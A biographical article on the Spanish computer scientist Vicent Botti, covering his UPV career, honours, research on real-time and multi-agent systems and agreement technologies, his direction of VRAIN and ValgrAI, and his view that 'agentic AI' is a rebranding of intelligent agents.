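# Vicent Botti: career, research and views on AI agents

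## Education, university career and honours

Vicent Botti Navarro is a Spanish computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI), particularly software agents. He is a full professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), a public technical university, where he has headed GTI-IA, a research group on agents. He also directs VRAIN, the university's AI institute, and ValgrAI, a regional graduate school and research network. Spanish documents give his first name as either Vicent, the Valencian form, or Vicente, sometimes with the middle initial J.

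An intelligent agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts in it on its own to meet its design goals. Researchers usually expect an agent to be autonomous, reactive, proactive and social. An autonomous agent chooses its actions without a person directing each step. A reactive agent detects changes around it and responds while the response is still useful. A proactive agent can take the initiative in pursuing a goal when no event has prompted it. A social agent can exchange messages with other agents or with people to cooperate or bargain.

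A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and cooperate, compete or negotiate. Suppose five colleagues want to meet for an hour this week, and each has a calendar program that acts for its owner. The first program finds a free hour and proposes Tuesday at ten. Two others accept, one refuses because its owner takes a child to school then, and the fifth offers Wednesday afternoon, which they all accept. When a client's visit later fills one owner's afternoon, that owner's program reopens the negotiation without being asked. No program can see all five calendars and the owners' preferences conflict, so the programs have to find a time by exchanging offers. Much of the theory of multi-agent systems concerns how to design such exchanges so that they finish and produce a result every party can accept.

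Botti and Andrés Terrasa supervised Carrascosa Casamayor's doctoral thesis at the UPV, *Meta-razonamiento en Agentes con Restricciones Temporales Críticas*, on agents that work under critical time limits. In it, Carrascosa Casamayor ranked the agent approach to building software among the most important computational models of recent times.

### Education and first years at the UPV

Botti holds a doctorate. Carrascosa Casamayor gives him the title of doctor on the title page of the thesis Botti supervised (while misspelling his second surname), and Spanish universities require thesis supervisors to hold a doctorate. The subject, year and awarding university of his doctorate are unconfirmed, as are those of his earlier degrees.

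Botti began teaching at the UPV in 1984, according to *Distinguished Leadership in Artificial Intelligence and Computer Science Innovation*, an instructor profile on the online course platform Riseupp. The profile is the only source for this date and a weak one, since it is out of date on at least one of his posts, although a starting year, unlike a job title, does not change. The date is also consistent with a 2018 statement by the bank BBVA, which credited him with three decades of work on AI.

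If Botti arrived at the UPV in 1984, computing was still very new there. The university opened its first computing school in 1982, according to the second volume of its own history, *Memoria Viva* (2025). Two years is too short to complete a full degree at that school and join the staff, so his first degree almost certainly came from another UPV school or another university.

Justo Nieto, the rector from 1986 to 2004, told the journalist Francisco Pérez Puche in UPV's *Memoria Viva. Tomo I* (2025) that before his reforms the university had about 12,000 students and too few teachers, many of whom also worked for companies, practised privately or lived in another city. He said that staff did very little research, "salvo honrosas excepciones" (with honourable exceptions), and that the number of students attending in person later rose to 35,000. Nieto had some interest in making the earlier university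 look bleak, but the broad picture is plausible for a young technical university. A lecturer who wanted a research career in AI there in the mid-1980s would have found little existing research to join.

Botti is now a *catedrático*, the highest rank of professor in Spain. The date of his appointment is also unconfirmed, but it should be in Spain's official gazette, which publishes appointments to that rank. UPV's current computing school lists him as a professor and as director of the AI institute.

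### Management posts

Botti has served as the UPV's vice-rector for the development of information and communication technologies. Riseupp lists the post as current, but an announcement of 9 May 2025 (VRAIN, 2025) lists it among his past positions, separately from those he holds "en la actualidad" (at present). The VRAIN account is more reliable because Botti directs the institute and the announcement is dated.

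The exact years of Botti's term as vice-rector are unconfirmed. UPV's published list of everyone on its governing teams between 1986 and 2004 does not include him, so he most likely took office after Nieto's time as rector. According to Riseupp's profile, he also led UPValenciaX as vice-rector. This is the university's programme of open online courses on edX, a platform that Harvard and MIT launched in 2012. If the profile is right, part of his term fell after that year.

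In the spring of 2025, José E. Capilla, the rector of the UPV, began a new six-year term by creating a vice-rectorate for Digital Transformation. UPV's *José E. Capilla Creates Two New Vice-rectorates to Tackle the Challenges* (2025) reports that this office now supervises the university's information and communication technology. The reorganisation does not establish the date of Botti's departure, which may have come years earlier.

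VRAIN says Botti has also directed "varios departamentos y escuelas" (several departments and schools), but doesn't name them or give dates. The obvious candidates are the Department of Computer Systems and Computation, where Carrascosa Casamayor submitted the thesis that Botti supervised, and the computing school, but neither is confirmed. Even "the computing school" would be ambiguous without a date, because the school changed considerably over time. According to UPV, the university founded a lower-level school in 1982, turned it into a higher technical school from 2002, and completed its merger with a separate Faculty of Informatics in 2009.

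In July 2025 Botti was director of an AI *cátedra* at the UPV, funded by Spain's State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. *Cátedra* translates as "chair", but this type is a programme of activities, separate from his professorship, and carries no academic rank. Its activities that month included a free three-day summer school on AI and environmental sustainability, which UPV (2025) scheduled Botti to open with the vice-rector for students, José Alberto Conejero.

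### Honours

Botti received the earliest of his main honours from the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence (AEPIA) in 2005. VRAIN calls it a recognition of a scientific career in AI, whereas Riseupp calls it a research prize. VRAIN's wording is more specific and is probably the award's real name. In 2017 Botti became a Fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, a federation of national AI societies that gives the title to a small share of their members for sustained contributions to the field. VRAIN does not list a fellowship of AEPIA among his main honours, and the year of any such appointment is unconfirmed.

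Botti won the José García Santesmases prize in 2018. It is one of Spain's national computing prizes, which date from 2005, and is named after the pioneer who built the country's first computers. The Spanish Computer Science Society (SCIE) awarded it jointly that year with the BBVA Foundation, the bank's research and culture arm.

Under the rules that Fundación BBVA (2017) published the previous December, the Santesmases prize goes to a researcher for significant contributions to computing over a lifetime, including promotion and support of the discipline as well as research. A different award, the Aritmel prize, is for outstanding scientific contributions by researchers under 55. Botti's prize could therefore reward building groups and institutions as well as scientific results. Candidates had to be nominated by a school, department, research institute, scientific society or professional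 association, or by at least ten scientists in the field. A jury of ten experts, half appointed by the society and half by the foundation, made the decision. Anyone who had proposed or recommended a candidate could not sit on the jury. The winner received a commemorative figure and no money, while young researchers honoured under the same scheme received 5,000 euros each.

The rules also obliged the jury to give reasons. Fundación BBVA summarised them in one line of its *Memoria Anual 2018* (2019), honouring Botti for his long and brilliant career in artificial intelligence without singling out any theory, system or paper. His entry is less detailed than that of Ricardo Baeza-Yates of the Universitat Pompeu Fabra, who won the Ángela Ruiz Robles prize the same year and whose entry mentions knowledge transfer, new jobs and new markets.

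BBVA (2018) was more specific in its report on the ceremony, held in Madrid on 30 October. It highlighted Botti's attempt to model how loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size, affects economic decisions. A homeowner, for instance, may refuse a fair offer because it is less than they paid for the house. Researchers can use such a model to study how sellers behave in different types of market and how particular events change their decisions, and to simulate crisis management. BBVA named emergency management, healthcare and video games as other areas of use. It presented the modelling as one of Botti's goals and gave no results, so the passage is better evidence of his interests in 2018 than of what the jury rewarded.

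Botti's most recent honour is a Premio Magno a la Excelencia, which he received in 2025 from the Professional Association of Doctors of the Valencian Community, whose members hold doctorates in any field. The association also honoured María Josefa Ridaura, Juan Carlos Crespo and Ana Lluch at the gala, its second. Its president, José Tárrega, argued there that people with doctorates still lack the recognition and leadership they deserve in society. The Premio Magno is a regional award for academic, scientific and human excellence in general, unlike the Santesmases prize, which is judged by specialists in computing.

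According to VRAIN, the association chose Botti for his career and for his contribution as a pioneer, in Spain and in Europe, of artificial intelligence, multi-agent systems and agreement technologies. Agreement technologies are methods, such as negotiation, argumentation and norms, by which software agents reach and keep agreements. VRAIN was describing its own director when it called him a pioneer. Revista Nuve's *Investigadores que dejan huella en la sociedad, Vicent Botti* repeats the description, but it follows VRAIN's text almost sentence for sentence and so adds no independent support. At the gala, Botti said that he shared the prize with everyone who had worked with him over his career, and that he had always tried to combine applied and scientific research.

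## Research on software agents with the GTI-IA group

GTI-IA stands for Grupo de Tecnología Informática-Inteligencia Artificial. Its founder and founding date are unconfirmed. The 2011 article *Agreement Computing*, by Sierra, Botti and Ossowski, lists Botti as head of the group and a serving vice-rector, and gives 1990 as the year of his doctorate in computer science from the UPV. VRAIN's *Three Decades of AI Research* traces the AI work of the groups that now form the institute, including GTI-IA, to the early 1990s. By 1994 Botti was working with Barber, Onaindia and Crespo on blackboards, which are shared memories that separate programs use to exchange partial results.

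His work on real-time agents used this idea and continued through the 2000s. He also began working on manufacturing in the middle of that decade and on agreement technologies in about 2007. Since about 2014 he has also published on agents that model emotions. Several of these extend a BDI architecture, an agent design built on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so that a mood or personality trait can change the agent's decisions. GTI-IA justifies this work by arguing that people often reject perfectly rational systems.

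### The ARTIS architecture

A real-time agent must respond before a fixed deadline. According to *Formal Modeling of Dynamic Environments for Real-Time Agents* (2003), ARTIS is for "hard" real-time systems, in which a late answer has catastrophic consequences. For example, a robot fails if it finds the perfect way around an obstacle too late to avoid hitting it. Such deadlines are difficult for AI to meet because many of its methods search through possibilities, and nobody can say beforehand how long the search will take.

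In her 1996 doctoral thesis at the UPV, Ana García-Fornes described ARTIS, an architecture for intelligent real-time systems. Botti, Carrascosa and colleagues applied it to agents in *Modelling Agents in Hard Real-Time Environments* (1999). An ARTIS agent must have a basic answer ready on time, and it looks for a better one only if it has time to spare.

An ARTIS agent contains smaller components called in-agents, which each handle one part of the problem and share results through a blackboard. In *Hybrid multi-agent architecture as a real-time problem-solving model*, Carrascosa, Bajo and colleagues (2006) divide in-agents into critical and non-critical. A critical in-agent has a deadline and two layers: a reflex layer that produces a minimally acceptable answer, and a deliberative layer that tries to improve it. A non-critical in-agent has only the deliberative layer, so the agent can run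 without it when time is short.

To guarantee that the reflex layers meet their deadlines, the designer establishes the longest time each can take and checks mathematically, before the agent runs, that all of them will finish on time even if every one takes that long. While the agent is running, one scheduler chooses the next mandatory task, and a "slack-stealing" algorithm calculates how much processor time is free without endangering a deadline. A second scheduler gives that time to the deliberative layers, choosing among them based on how much quality each is likely to add.

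In an example with invented numbers, a robot must send a command to its motors every 100 milliseconds. Avoiding obstacles takes at most 30 milliseconds, checking the battery 15, handling an urgent message 40 and sending the command 5. At most one urgent message can arrive per cycle, so the worst case is 90 milliseconds, which is within the 100-millisecond limit.

In a quiet cycle, when no message arrives, the obstacle check takes 25 milliseconds and the battery check takes 10. The robot reserves 5 milliseconds for the command, which leaves 60. It uses 40 of them to find a smoother path, then starts a further improvement that needs 30. Only 20 remain, so it drops the unfinished attempt and uses the smoother path. In the next cycle, a message arrives and every task takes its maximum time. That leaves only 10 milliseconds, which is too short for either improvement, so the robot uses the plain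 reflex answer. It moves more clumsily but still sends the command on time.

An ARTIS agent also has several behaviours, each a set of in-agents suited to one kind of situation, and runs one behaviour at a time. The designer has to check the switches between behaviours as well. Carrascosa Casamayor's thesis added rules by which the agent adapts its reasoning to the situation. The proof holds only if no reflex layer takes longer than the worst-case time the designer assumed.

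### Planning in spare time

The reflex layers could keep a robot safe but couldn't plan its longer tasks. Bajo, Julián and colleagues from Salamanca and Valencia, including Botti, added a planner for these tasks in *An execution time planner for the ARTIS agent architecture* (2008). Their test case was a robot that carries letters and packages between offices on one floor of a university department.

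The planner is itself an in-agent. It starts when a new delivery request arrives, or when something such as a closed door makes the current plan impossible. It first checks whether the plan can still work and, if not, changes it or makes another. It then tries to improve the result if there is time, and finally starts the plan.

The planner saves time by reusing old plans, a technique called case-based planning. It retrieves past rounds with similar stops and restrictions, adapts one to the present problem, evaluates the outcome and stores the new experience. If a retrieved plan took less time than the robot now has, the robot can set off on it while the planner looks for a better one. The planner calculates a time limit for that search from the time available and the times recorded in the retrieved cases.

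The planner measures the efficiency of a plan as

Eff = #(O′ ∩ O) / #R′

where O is the set of objectives, O′ the results achieved, R′ the resources consumed, and # means the number of items in a set. A plan that achieves eight objectives with four units of battery has an efficiency of 2. The planner looks for plans whose efficiency stays constant from start to finish, on the argument that these carry the least risk if the surroundings change. Among them it picks the one with the most other known plans close to it, using a tool from geometry, the Jacobi field, to measure how far neighbouring plans spread apart. A robot that has to abandon such a plan halfway should find an alternative nearby.

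In one simulated run, the robot had 32 collection and delivery points, most with their own time windows. On its first route, it would have reached point 30 after 2,628 seconds. When the robot was at point 17, a message changed the window for point 30 to between 2,300 and 2,385 seconds. The planner moved that stop earlier in the route, so that the robot would arrive at 2,220 seconds and wait for the window to open. The new route ended at 2,783 seconds, five seconds sooner than the original and well within the battery limit of 3,390.

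Bajo and colleagues then compared ARTIS with and without the planner, repeating each experiment on mail frequency a hundred times. With the planner, about 90 per cent of deliveries were on time even at the highest frequency of requests, and the average delivery time hardly rose. Without it, both got much worse. However, the robot without the planner handled requests in the order they arrived, crossing the building and back if necessary, so almost any sensible route planner would have beaten it. The experiment is good evidence that planning can be added to ARTIS, but weak evidence that this planner is better than others.

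The 90 per cent figure also means that one delivery in ten was late, since the hard guarantee covered the robot's safety but not the delivery of post. Bajo and colleagues noted that the planner must accumulate past cases before it becomes efficient, and they tested it only in simulation.

### SIMBA and RT-Message

SIMBA, a platform from 2002, lets several ARTIS agents work together. One early design used it to control a residential building. Each agent runs on a different computer, and a manager agent keeps a directory of the agents and the services they offer. The platform follows the standards of FIPA, a body that set common rules for agent communication, so its agents can exchange messages with agents on other FIPA platforms.

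Carrascosa and colleagues used SIMBA for an earlier version of the mail experiment, with several robots and the planner in a separate agent. A robot that met an obstacle it couldn't get past had to request a new route from that agent. Carrascosa and colleagues acknowledged a serious limit of SIMBA, which did not guarantee that messages would arrive on time or without errors. Each ARTIS agent could meet its own deadlines, but a team of them could not guarantee a joint answer by a given time. The 2008 version removed one such exchange by putting the planner inside the ARTIS agent. Soler, Julián and colleagues (2004) addressed the communication problem itself in *Real-Time Extensions in Multi-agent Communication*.

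RT-Message is a method for designing multi-agent systems that must meet time limits. Julian and Botti (2004) based it on Message, an existing method for analysing and designing multi-agent systems. A suitable method has to account for time limits from the start, because a designer who leaves them until the program is written may find that no order of tasks can meet them.

### Manufacturing systems

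In his manufacturing research, Botti distributes decisions among software agents. In GTI-IA's description, an agent models and controls every component or resource in the factory, and the agents cooperate to solve problems that none could solve alone. In a conventional factory, by contrast, a central program often draws up the production schedule. If a machine breaks down, that program has to revise the whole schedule, and work may stop in the meantime.

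Suppose a drill fails with six orders waiting. The agents for those orders request offers from the other machines' agents, and each replies with the time at which its machine could do the job. The urgent orders take the early slots and the rest wait. The agents for the other orders in the factory do not have to change anything. This approach is flexible, but a series of sensible local choices may produce a worse overall schedule than a good central program would.

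Much of this work concerns "holonic" manufacturing, in which a unit, such as a robot arm, can be complete in itself and also part of a larger unit, such as an assembly cell. By 2005 Botti, Adriana Giret and Valero had proposed a method for designing such systems, which drew on an existing agent method and on techniques for real-time behaviour. Botti later published on simulating these systems and on opening them to outside services. The group also studies how agents can share out energy fairly and balance environmental goals against cost and time.

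### Agreement technologies

Agreement technologies deal with settings such as the open internet, where software agents belong to different people and cannot inspect each other's code. In a factory, by contrast, one owner can usually give all the agents compatible goals. Sierra and colleagues divided any interaction between two agents with different owners into two phases. The agents first generate an agreement and then carry it out.

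In this invented example, a rice grower needs 10,000 cubic metres of irrigation water, and an orchard owner has that much to spare. The grower's agent may pay up to 30 cents a cubic metre and the owner's agent may accept no less than 20, but neither agent knows the other's limit.

They first agree on what "delivered" means. Because some water leaks away between the main canal and the field, they decide to measure it at the canal gate. They also accept the local rule that ends all transfers on 31 August, agree to a penalty for short delivery, and give the canal company's agent the job of opening the gate.

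The owner's agent then asks for 36 cents and the grower's agent offers 16. After several rounds, the asking price has fallen to 28 and the offer has risen to 23. The grower's agent then offers 26 if the water arrives before 10 July. The owner's agent accepts because the early date, which is very important for the rice, makes no difference to the orchard. If only 9,000 cubic metres pass the gate, the agents compare the reading with their agreement, apply the penalty and lower the owner's rating for future deals.

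The water example uses all five research areas that Sierra and colleagues listed: semantics (what the terms mean), norms, organisations, negotiation and trust. They compared the final check to type-checking, in which a programming language tests whether a value is of the right kind before a procedure uses it. Here, though, the agents write the terms themselves while they are running. Between 2011 and 2014, Botti published papers on agents for a market in water rights.

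The hardest problem is that an agent may break an agreement if it gains by doing so. Sierra and colleagues said that nobody had a definitive solution for services that run on someone else's computer. Trust ratings help, but they depend on past dealings, which new agents don't have.

Botti was an early contributor to agreement technologies, but he did not found the field or coin its name. In the handbook *Agreement Technologies* (preface dated July 2012), Ossowski traced the term to conversations that the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge had at a conference in 2004. Nicholas Jennings used it as the title of a lecture in 2005, and Carles Sierra defined the main research areas in 2007 for a large Spanish project.

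The field grew through COST Action IC0801, a European network that ran from 2008 to 2012. COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology) pays for researchers to coordinate work that their own countries fund. The Action brought together about 200 researchers from 25 European countries and eight institutions elsewhere, with a working group for each of the five areas. It ended with the field's first international conference, in Dubrovnik in October 2012.

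Botti and Vicente Julián were among the co-editors of the handbook *Agreement Technologies*. In its opening chapter, Ossowski, Sierra and Botti argued that software would increasingly need to make and carry out agreements while running. Wooldridge cautioned in his foreword that computers with human social skills were still some way off.

### Main collaborators

Julián has worked with Botti on the widest range of subjects, from ARTIS, SIMBA and RT-Message to agreement technologies. Carlos Carrascosa worked with him on how real-time agents reason, and José Soler on SIMBA, the subject of Soler's 2003 thesis. Javier Bajo and Juan Manuel Corchado contributed case-based planning from Salamanca. Sierra, at the Spanish research council's AI institute, and Ossowski, at the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid, worked with him on the theory of agreements.

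Víctor Sánchez-Anguix worked with Botti on negotiation. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016), which first appeared in a journal in 2013, concerns bargaining between two agents with complex preferences. For example, the value of an early delivery may depend on the quantity. To handle such cases, an evolutionary method combines and alters promising offers to produce new ones. Sánchez-Anguix and Botti also studied teams of agents that must agree among themselves before bargaining with others.

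Elena del Val and Botti studied how an agent in a large network can find, without a central directory, another agent that offers the service it needs. They also worked with Javier Palanca on where to put charging stations for electric cars. More recently, Botti and Palanca have used category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them, to explain how machine learning works.

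### Recent papers

*Transparent Semantic Spaces* (2025) belongs to that last project. It concerns word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words as points in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. Two well-known methods, Word2Vec and GloVe, learn the positions from large amounts of text, and it is hard to say afterwards why a word ended up where it did. Metric multidimensional scaling is easier to follow. It arranges points to match a table of distances, as one could redraw a map from the distances between cities.

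The paper describes a text by how its expressions can be extended and how probable each extension is. From this it builds a "semantic space" that doesn't depend on a chosen number of dimensions. Its main theorem shows that the embeddings of Word2Vec and GloVe are equivalent to those of metric scaling. The approach lets researchers look for bias, which the paper defines using asymmetric distances between words, before they make the embedding. The theorem covers an older type of model that gives each word one fixed position, so it does not by itself explain today's large language models.

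Another 2025 paper deals with dividing a class into teams under constraints. In 2023 Botti and co-authors had addressed this problem with integer linear programming, which can find the best possible division but may become very slow for large classes. The 2025 paper uses an evolutionary metaheuristic, which repeatedly changes and recombines good divisions. This is usually faster but doesn't guarantee the best division.

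He also published two papers that year on digital twins, computer models that follow the state of a real object such as a machine. One is about building twins with SPADE, an open-source agent platform, and the other is about connecting AI-driven twins in industry. Both continue the manufacturing research, but the agent is now attached to a detailed model of the machine it represents.

### Publications, projects and theses

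In May 2025 VRAIN credited Botti with more than 450 international publications, including 160 articles in high-impact journals, 300 conference papers and two research books. It also listed more than 98 competitively funded projects (50 with Botti as principal investigator), 21 technology-transfer contracts and more than 24 doctoral theses supervised.

The bibliographic site csauthors.net has a much lower figure, listing "at least 244 papers" from 1993 to 2025 in its profile *Vicent J. Botti*. The most likely reason is that such databases take their records from selected publishers and conferences, while a researcher's own list can include national meetings, small workshops and book chapters. His work may also be split across several profiles because his first name appears in two forms.

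The database profile omits his opening chapter in the 2012 handbook and *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), his paper on the current fashion for "agentic" AI. Sierra and colleagues credited him with over 200 refereed publications in 2011, so VRAIN's total implies roughly 250 more by 2025. The profile lists only about 120 from 2012 onward. Its figure is best read as a minimum, and VRAIN's figure is the institute's own count of its director's work.

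## Directing VRAIN and ValgrAI

Botti has directed VRAIN since 2019 and was presenting ValgrAI in public by early 2021. VRAIN carries out research inside the UPV, while ValgrAI coordinates training and research across the region.

### The creation of VRAIN

Six UPV research groups, including Botti's GTI-IA, set up VRAIN in April 2019. MLLP, another of the six, published the fullest account the following month, *vrAIn, the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is born* (2019). It reported that the institute had more than 70 founding researchers and that Botti had been elected its first director. "Founding director" is therefore a fair description of him, but "founder" alone would exaggerate his part. Who first suggested bringing the groups together is unconfirmed.

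The new institute soon joined CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories now known as CAIRNE. It also had an interest in a meeting in Brussels on 28 May 2019 about European funding for a network of AI excellence centres. Applicants for such funding usually need partners in other countries, and those partners can probably find one large institute more easily than six small groups.

VRAIN began in 2019 as an internal structure of the university. It needed the regional government's approval to become a university research institute, which VRAIN describes as the highest category of research body in Spanish universities. UPV approved a proposal to create the institute, and the government legally established it by Decree 78/2021 of 4 June 2021. Botti called the recognition a reward for a long period of hard work. He told VRAIN that AI was now everywhere, but "we have been researching and applying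 it for more than 30 years".

### The research groups

In 2020 VRAIN merged with PROS, a software-engineering centre that dates from 2008. VRAIN had seven groups when it won recognition in 2021 and has eight now, so VertexLit, a laboratory for interactive technologies, joined after that recognition. The formal-languages group was called TLCC in 2019 and is now ALFA, most likely after a name change.

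| Group | Field | Joined | Representative on VRAIN's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFA | Automata and formal languages | 2019, probably as TLCC | Damián López |
| ELiRF | Language engineering and pattern recognition | 2019 | Lluís Hurtado |
| ELP | Logic programming | 2019 | Salvador Lucas |
| GTI-IA | Software agents and other AI | 2019 | Ana García-Fornes |
| MiST | Software technology | 2019 | Germán Vidal |
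| MLLP | Machine learning and language processing | 2019 | Jorge Civera |
| PROS | Methods of producing software | 2020 | Vicente Pelechano |
| VertexLit | Interactive technologies | After June 2021 | Jordi Linares |

Botti's own subject, intelligent agents, is a small part of what he directs. It shares one of VRAIN's nine research areas with human-centred AI, and the other eight include language processing, planning, machine learning and checking software for errors. VRAIN does not include all of the UPV's AI research, because PRHLT, a centre for pattern recognition and language technology, has remained separate.

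### How the institute works

The Universitat Politècnica de València adopted the institute's rules, the *Reglament de l'Institut Universitari Valencià d'Investigació en Intel·ligència Artificial-VRAIN* (2021), in July 2021. After an election, the rector appoints the director to a four-year term. Candidates must belong to the institute, hold a doctorate and have passed at least two official evaluations of their research. A director may serve no more than two terms in a row. The dates of Botti's elections under these rules are unconfirmed, but if his first term began in 2021, a second full term would end in 2029.

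The director represents the institute, proposes its yearly programme and budget, and has to account for both. He also chooses the deputy directors and the secretary, but the rector must appoint them. The main check on him is the institute's council, which must meet at least twice a year. Botti answers largely to fellow scientists, because researchers who earn a doctorate become full members of the council at the start of the next calendar year.

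He chairs the council, sets its agenda and has the casting vote in a tie, but any member can add an item to the agenda, and 30 per cent of members can force a meeting. The director must carry out the council's "agreements" but does not have to follow its "proposals". A third of the members can also ask for an early election of the director, and if an absolute majority supports this, the request goes to the university.

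At VRAIN, Botti is responsible for strategic direction and the overall research vision. He shares the leadership with three colleagues. José María Sempere, the scientific director, oversees scientific strategy and research quality. Oscar Pastor handles international work and work with companies, and María José Ramírez Quintana, the secretary general, coordinates the institute's activities. The four sit on a thirteen-member scientific and technical committee, which also includes one representative from each group and one from the management staff. Seven people provide administrative and technical support.

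### Staff and funding

VRAIN has grown considerably since 2019, but its present size is uncertain. AI4Europe's *Universitat Politècnica de València*, an undated directory entry, gives 110 researchers. VRAIN gives more than 176 on its home page and calls itself one of Spain's largest dedicated AI research centres. The higher figure is older than it looks, because VRAIN explains in its list of key facts that such numbers are minimum cumulative values from its 2022 annual report. The directory may also have left out some of the 81 doctoral researchers included in that list.

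The institute's best-known funding figure, more than €18 million since 2000, also comes from the 2022 report and is almost certainly too low now. According to VRAIN's *Newsletter mayo 2025* (2025), the institute had over €15.8 million in competitive funding between 2020 and 2024, or about €3.2 million a year. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some money twice, but together they show that most of the growth is recent.

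VRAIN took in €4,490,010 of outside research money in 2025, according to the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) report *Resultados de las actividades de investigación, desarrollo tecnológico e innovación*. This was the third-highest total among the UPV's 23 university institutes, after the telecommunications institute with €22.3 million and an institute for engines and clean transport with €6 million. VRAIN's share was just under 4 per cent of the university's €120 million.

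VRAIN received €3,704,099 from grants and €785,911 from contracts, which cover consultancy, paid research, technical tests, licences and company-sponsored programmes. Grants made up 82 per cent of its income, compared with 66 per cent for the UPV as a whole. VRAIN advertises 35 AI services and 24 software products and patents to companies and public bodies, but its work for clients still brings in much less income than its publicly funded research.

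One of its company programmes is a *cátedra* with the telecoms firm Telefónica, which scheduled a day for selecting digital talent among UPV students on 1 October 2026. VRAIN also runs free public lectures with the City of Arts and Sciences, Valencia's science and culture complex. The autumn 2026 lectures were by Jordi Linares on AI in classrooms and Oscar Pastor on genomic medicine.

### ValgrAI

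In March 2021 Botti presented the plan for ValgrAI at an event at the Universitat Jaume I in Castelló, where the university also showed its own AI research, patents and equipment. UJI (2021) listed Nuria Oliver, the regional government's commissioner for AI strategy, among the participants.

The year the foundation was created is less certain. The only source is a draft Wikipedia article that gives 2022, and an editor rejected the draft in January 2026 for lack of independent sources. The date is still plausible, because ValgrAI was advertising doctoral grants in 2023 and its prizes reached their fourth edition in 2026, which puts the first in 2023 if they are annual.

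ValgrAI describes itself as a non-profit foundation whose members are the Generalitat Valenciana (the regional government), companies and the region's five public universities. These are the Universitat de València, the UPV, the University of Alicante, the Universitat Jaume I and the Miguel Hernández University in Elche. The Generalitat's *Valgrai*, on its education department's website, lists the same members. The amount of public money the foundation receives is unconfirmed, but its accounts should be on its transparency portal.

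The master's degrees linked to ValgrAI belong to the universities, although ValgrAI calls itself a graduate school. It offers grants to master's students and runs its own shorter courses, many of them online. In 2026 its catalogue included an expert diploma in language processing, then in its third edition, and short certificates in AI ethics, AI in healthcare and AI for sustainable land use. Companies can order courses for their staff.

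A separate programme, Digital-IA, gives free introductory courses in AI and digital tools to residents of Valencian towns with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants, people a postgraduate school would not normally reach.

The foundation also tries to bring researchers and companies together. ValgrAI's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Alliance* invites researchers, students and professionals to exchange knowledge and technology. In November 2026 the alliance held an innovation day at the UPV's computing school, alongside the presentation of PGTEC, a project on extreme weather and emergencies. According to ValgrAI's *Jornada de presentación del proyecto PGTEC y AIIA Innovation Day*, managing extreme weather and emergencies requires closer work between public authorities, research centres and technology companies.

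### The 2026 forum and awards

The UPV also hosted ValgrAI's Scientific Council Forum, which was free to attend, on 2 and 3 July 2026. Diari València's *World AI Leaders to Meet in Valencia for VSCF 2026* announced talks by Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and José María Azorín of the Miguel Hernández University.

On 2 December ValgrAI presented its fourth AI awards at the Miguel Hernández University's film theatre in Elche. It gave ten prizes, eight of them to the students with the best academic record in a particular master's degree (ValgrAI, 2026). Three of the eight had studied at the UPV, two at Alicante and one at each of three other universities.

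Jordi Cantavella Ferrero won the prize for the best master's thesis with a multi-agent system for smart cities, a subject close to Botti's own research. The system answers questions about a city in ordinary language, using Valencia as the example. Several specialised agents search sources such as transport, environmental data, maps and public services, and combine what they find. If a resident asked which park with clean air is easiest to reach by bus, one agent could check the air readings and another the bus routes. VRAIN (2026) reported that the system was more accurate, flexible and efficient than traditional methods, but gave no figures. The remaining prize, for the best doctoral thesis, went to Juan José Cabrera Mora.

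Botti took part in the awards ceremony as director general of ValgrAI. VRAIN described the awards as a way to identify talent in Valencian universities and connect it with research and business.

### Posts in December 2026

VRAIN's report on the awards, dated 3 December 2026, names Botti as director of VRAIN and director general of ValgrAI. Revista Nuve also called him director general of ValgrAI in 2025. The rejected Wikipedia draft calls him general director and lists Ana Cidad as managing director, which suggests that someone else handles much of the daily administration.

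He remains a full professor at the UPV. He also sits on the scientific and technical steering committee of ConfIA, a network of ten Spanish universities for trustworthy AI, which the UPV helped found through VRAIN.

Two other posts are less certain. Revista Nuve's 2025 profile called Botti director of GTI-IA. Ana García-Fornes represents the group on the VRAIN committee, but this does not contradict the profile, because a group's representative need not be its head. Botti also directed a state-funded *cátedra* in July 2025, though whether he still does is unconfirmed. It is probably the one under ENIA, Spain's national AI strategy, that has a coordinator among VRAIN's support staff.

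## Public views on agentic AI, values and risk

Botti's best-documented opinion on current AI is that the term "agentic AI" is a "rebranding" of established concepts. Companies began using the term in the 2020s for systems, mostly built on large language models, that pursue a goal over many steps. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (June 2025), Botti argued that such a system is an intelligent agent, that a group of them is a multi-agent system, and that people should use those names.

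### The case against the new term

Botti begins by tracing the word "agentic" to social psychology in the 1970s, and credits the psychologist Albert Bandura with making it popular in a 1986 book. Bandura used it for people who act on purpose and on their own initiative, instead of only reacting to outside forces. To extend the idea from people to machines, Botti draws on a 1971 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that we can often predict a complicated system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does.

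He then compares the industry's description of agentic AI with Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 definition of an agent, which includes autonomy, reactivity, proactivity and social ability. A typical "agentic" assistant arranges a meeting, sends the emails and makes the payments without a person prompting each step. Botti finds that the older definition already covers all of this. The definition does not specify how an agent chooses its actions. His diagram of an agent shows that part as a box with a question mark, which a designer can fill with a planner, a set of rules or a language model.

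Botti's clearest example comes from an IBM article that presented agentic AI as a framework and AI agents as its building blocks. The article describes a smart home in which the overall system takes the owner's goal of saving energy and coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Botti replies that this is a multi-agent system whose agents cooperate, a subject researchers had already covered well.

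He also asks whether today's agents run a version of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) cycle, with a language model making some of the decisions. In the 1990s, AI researchers adapted the BDI architecture from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people reason about what to do. A BDI agent's beliefs are its stored information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are the outcomes it could aim for, and its intentions are the ones it has committed to. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, generates options, chooses which to commit to, and acts. It keeps an intention until it achieves it, finds it impossible or replaces it with a more important one.

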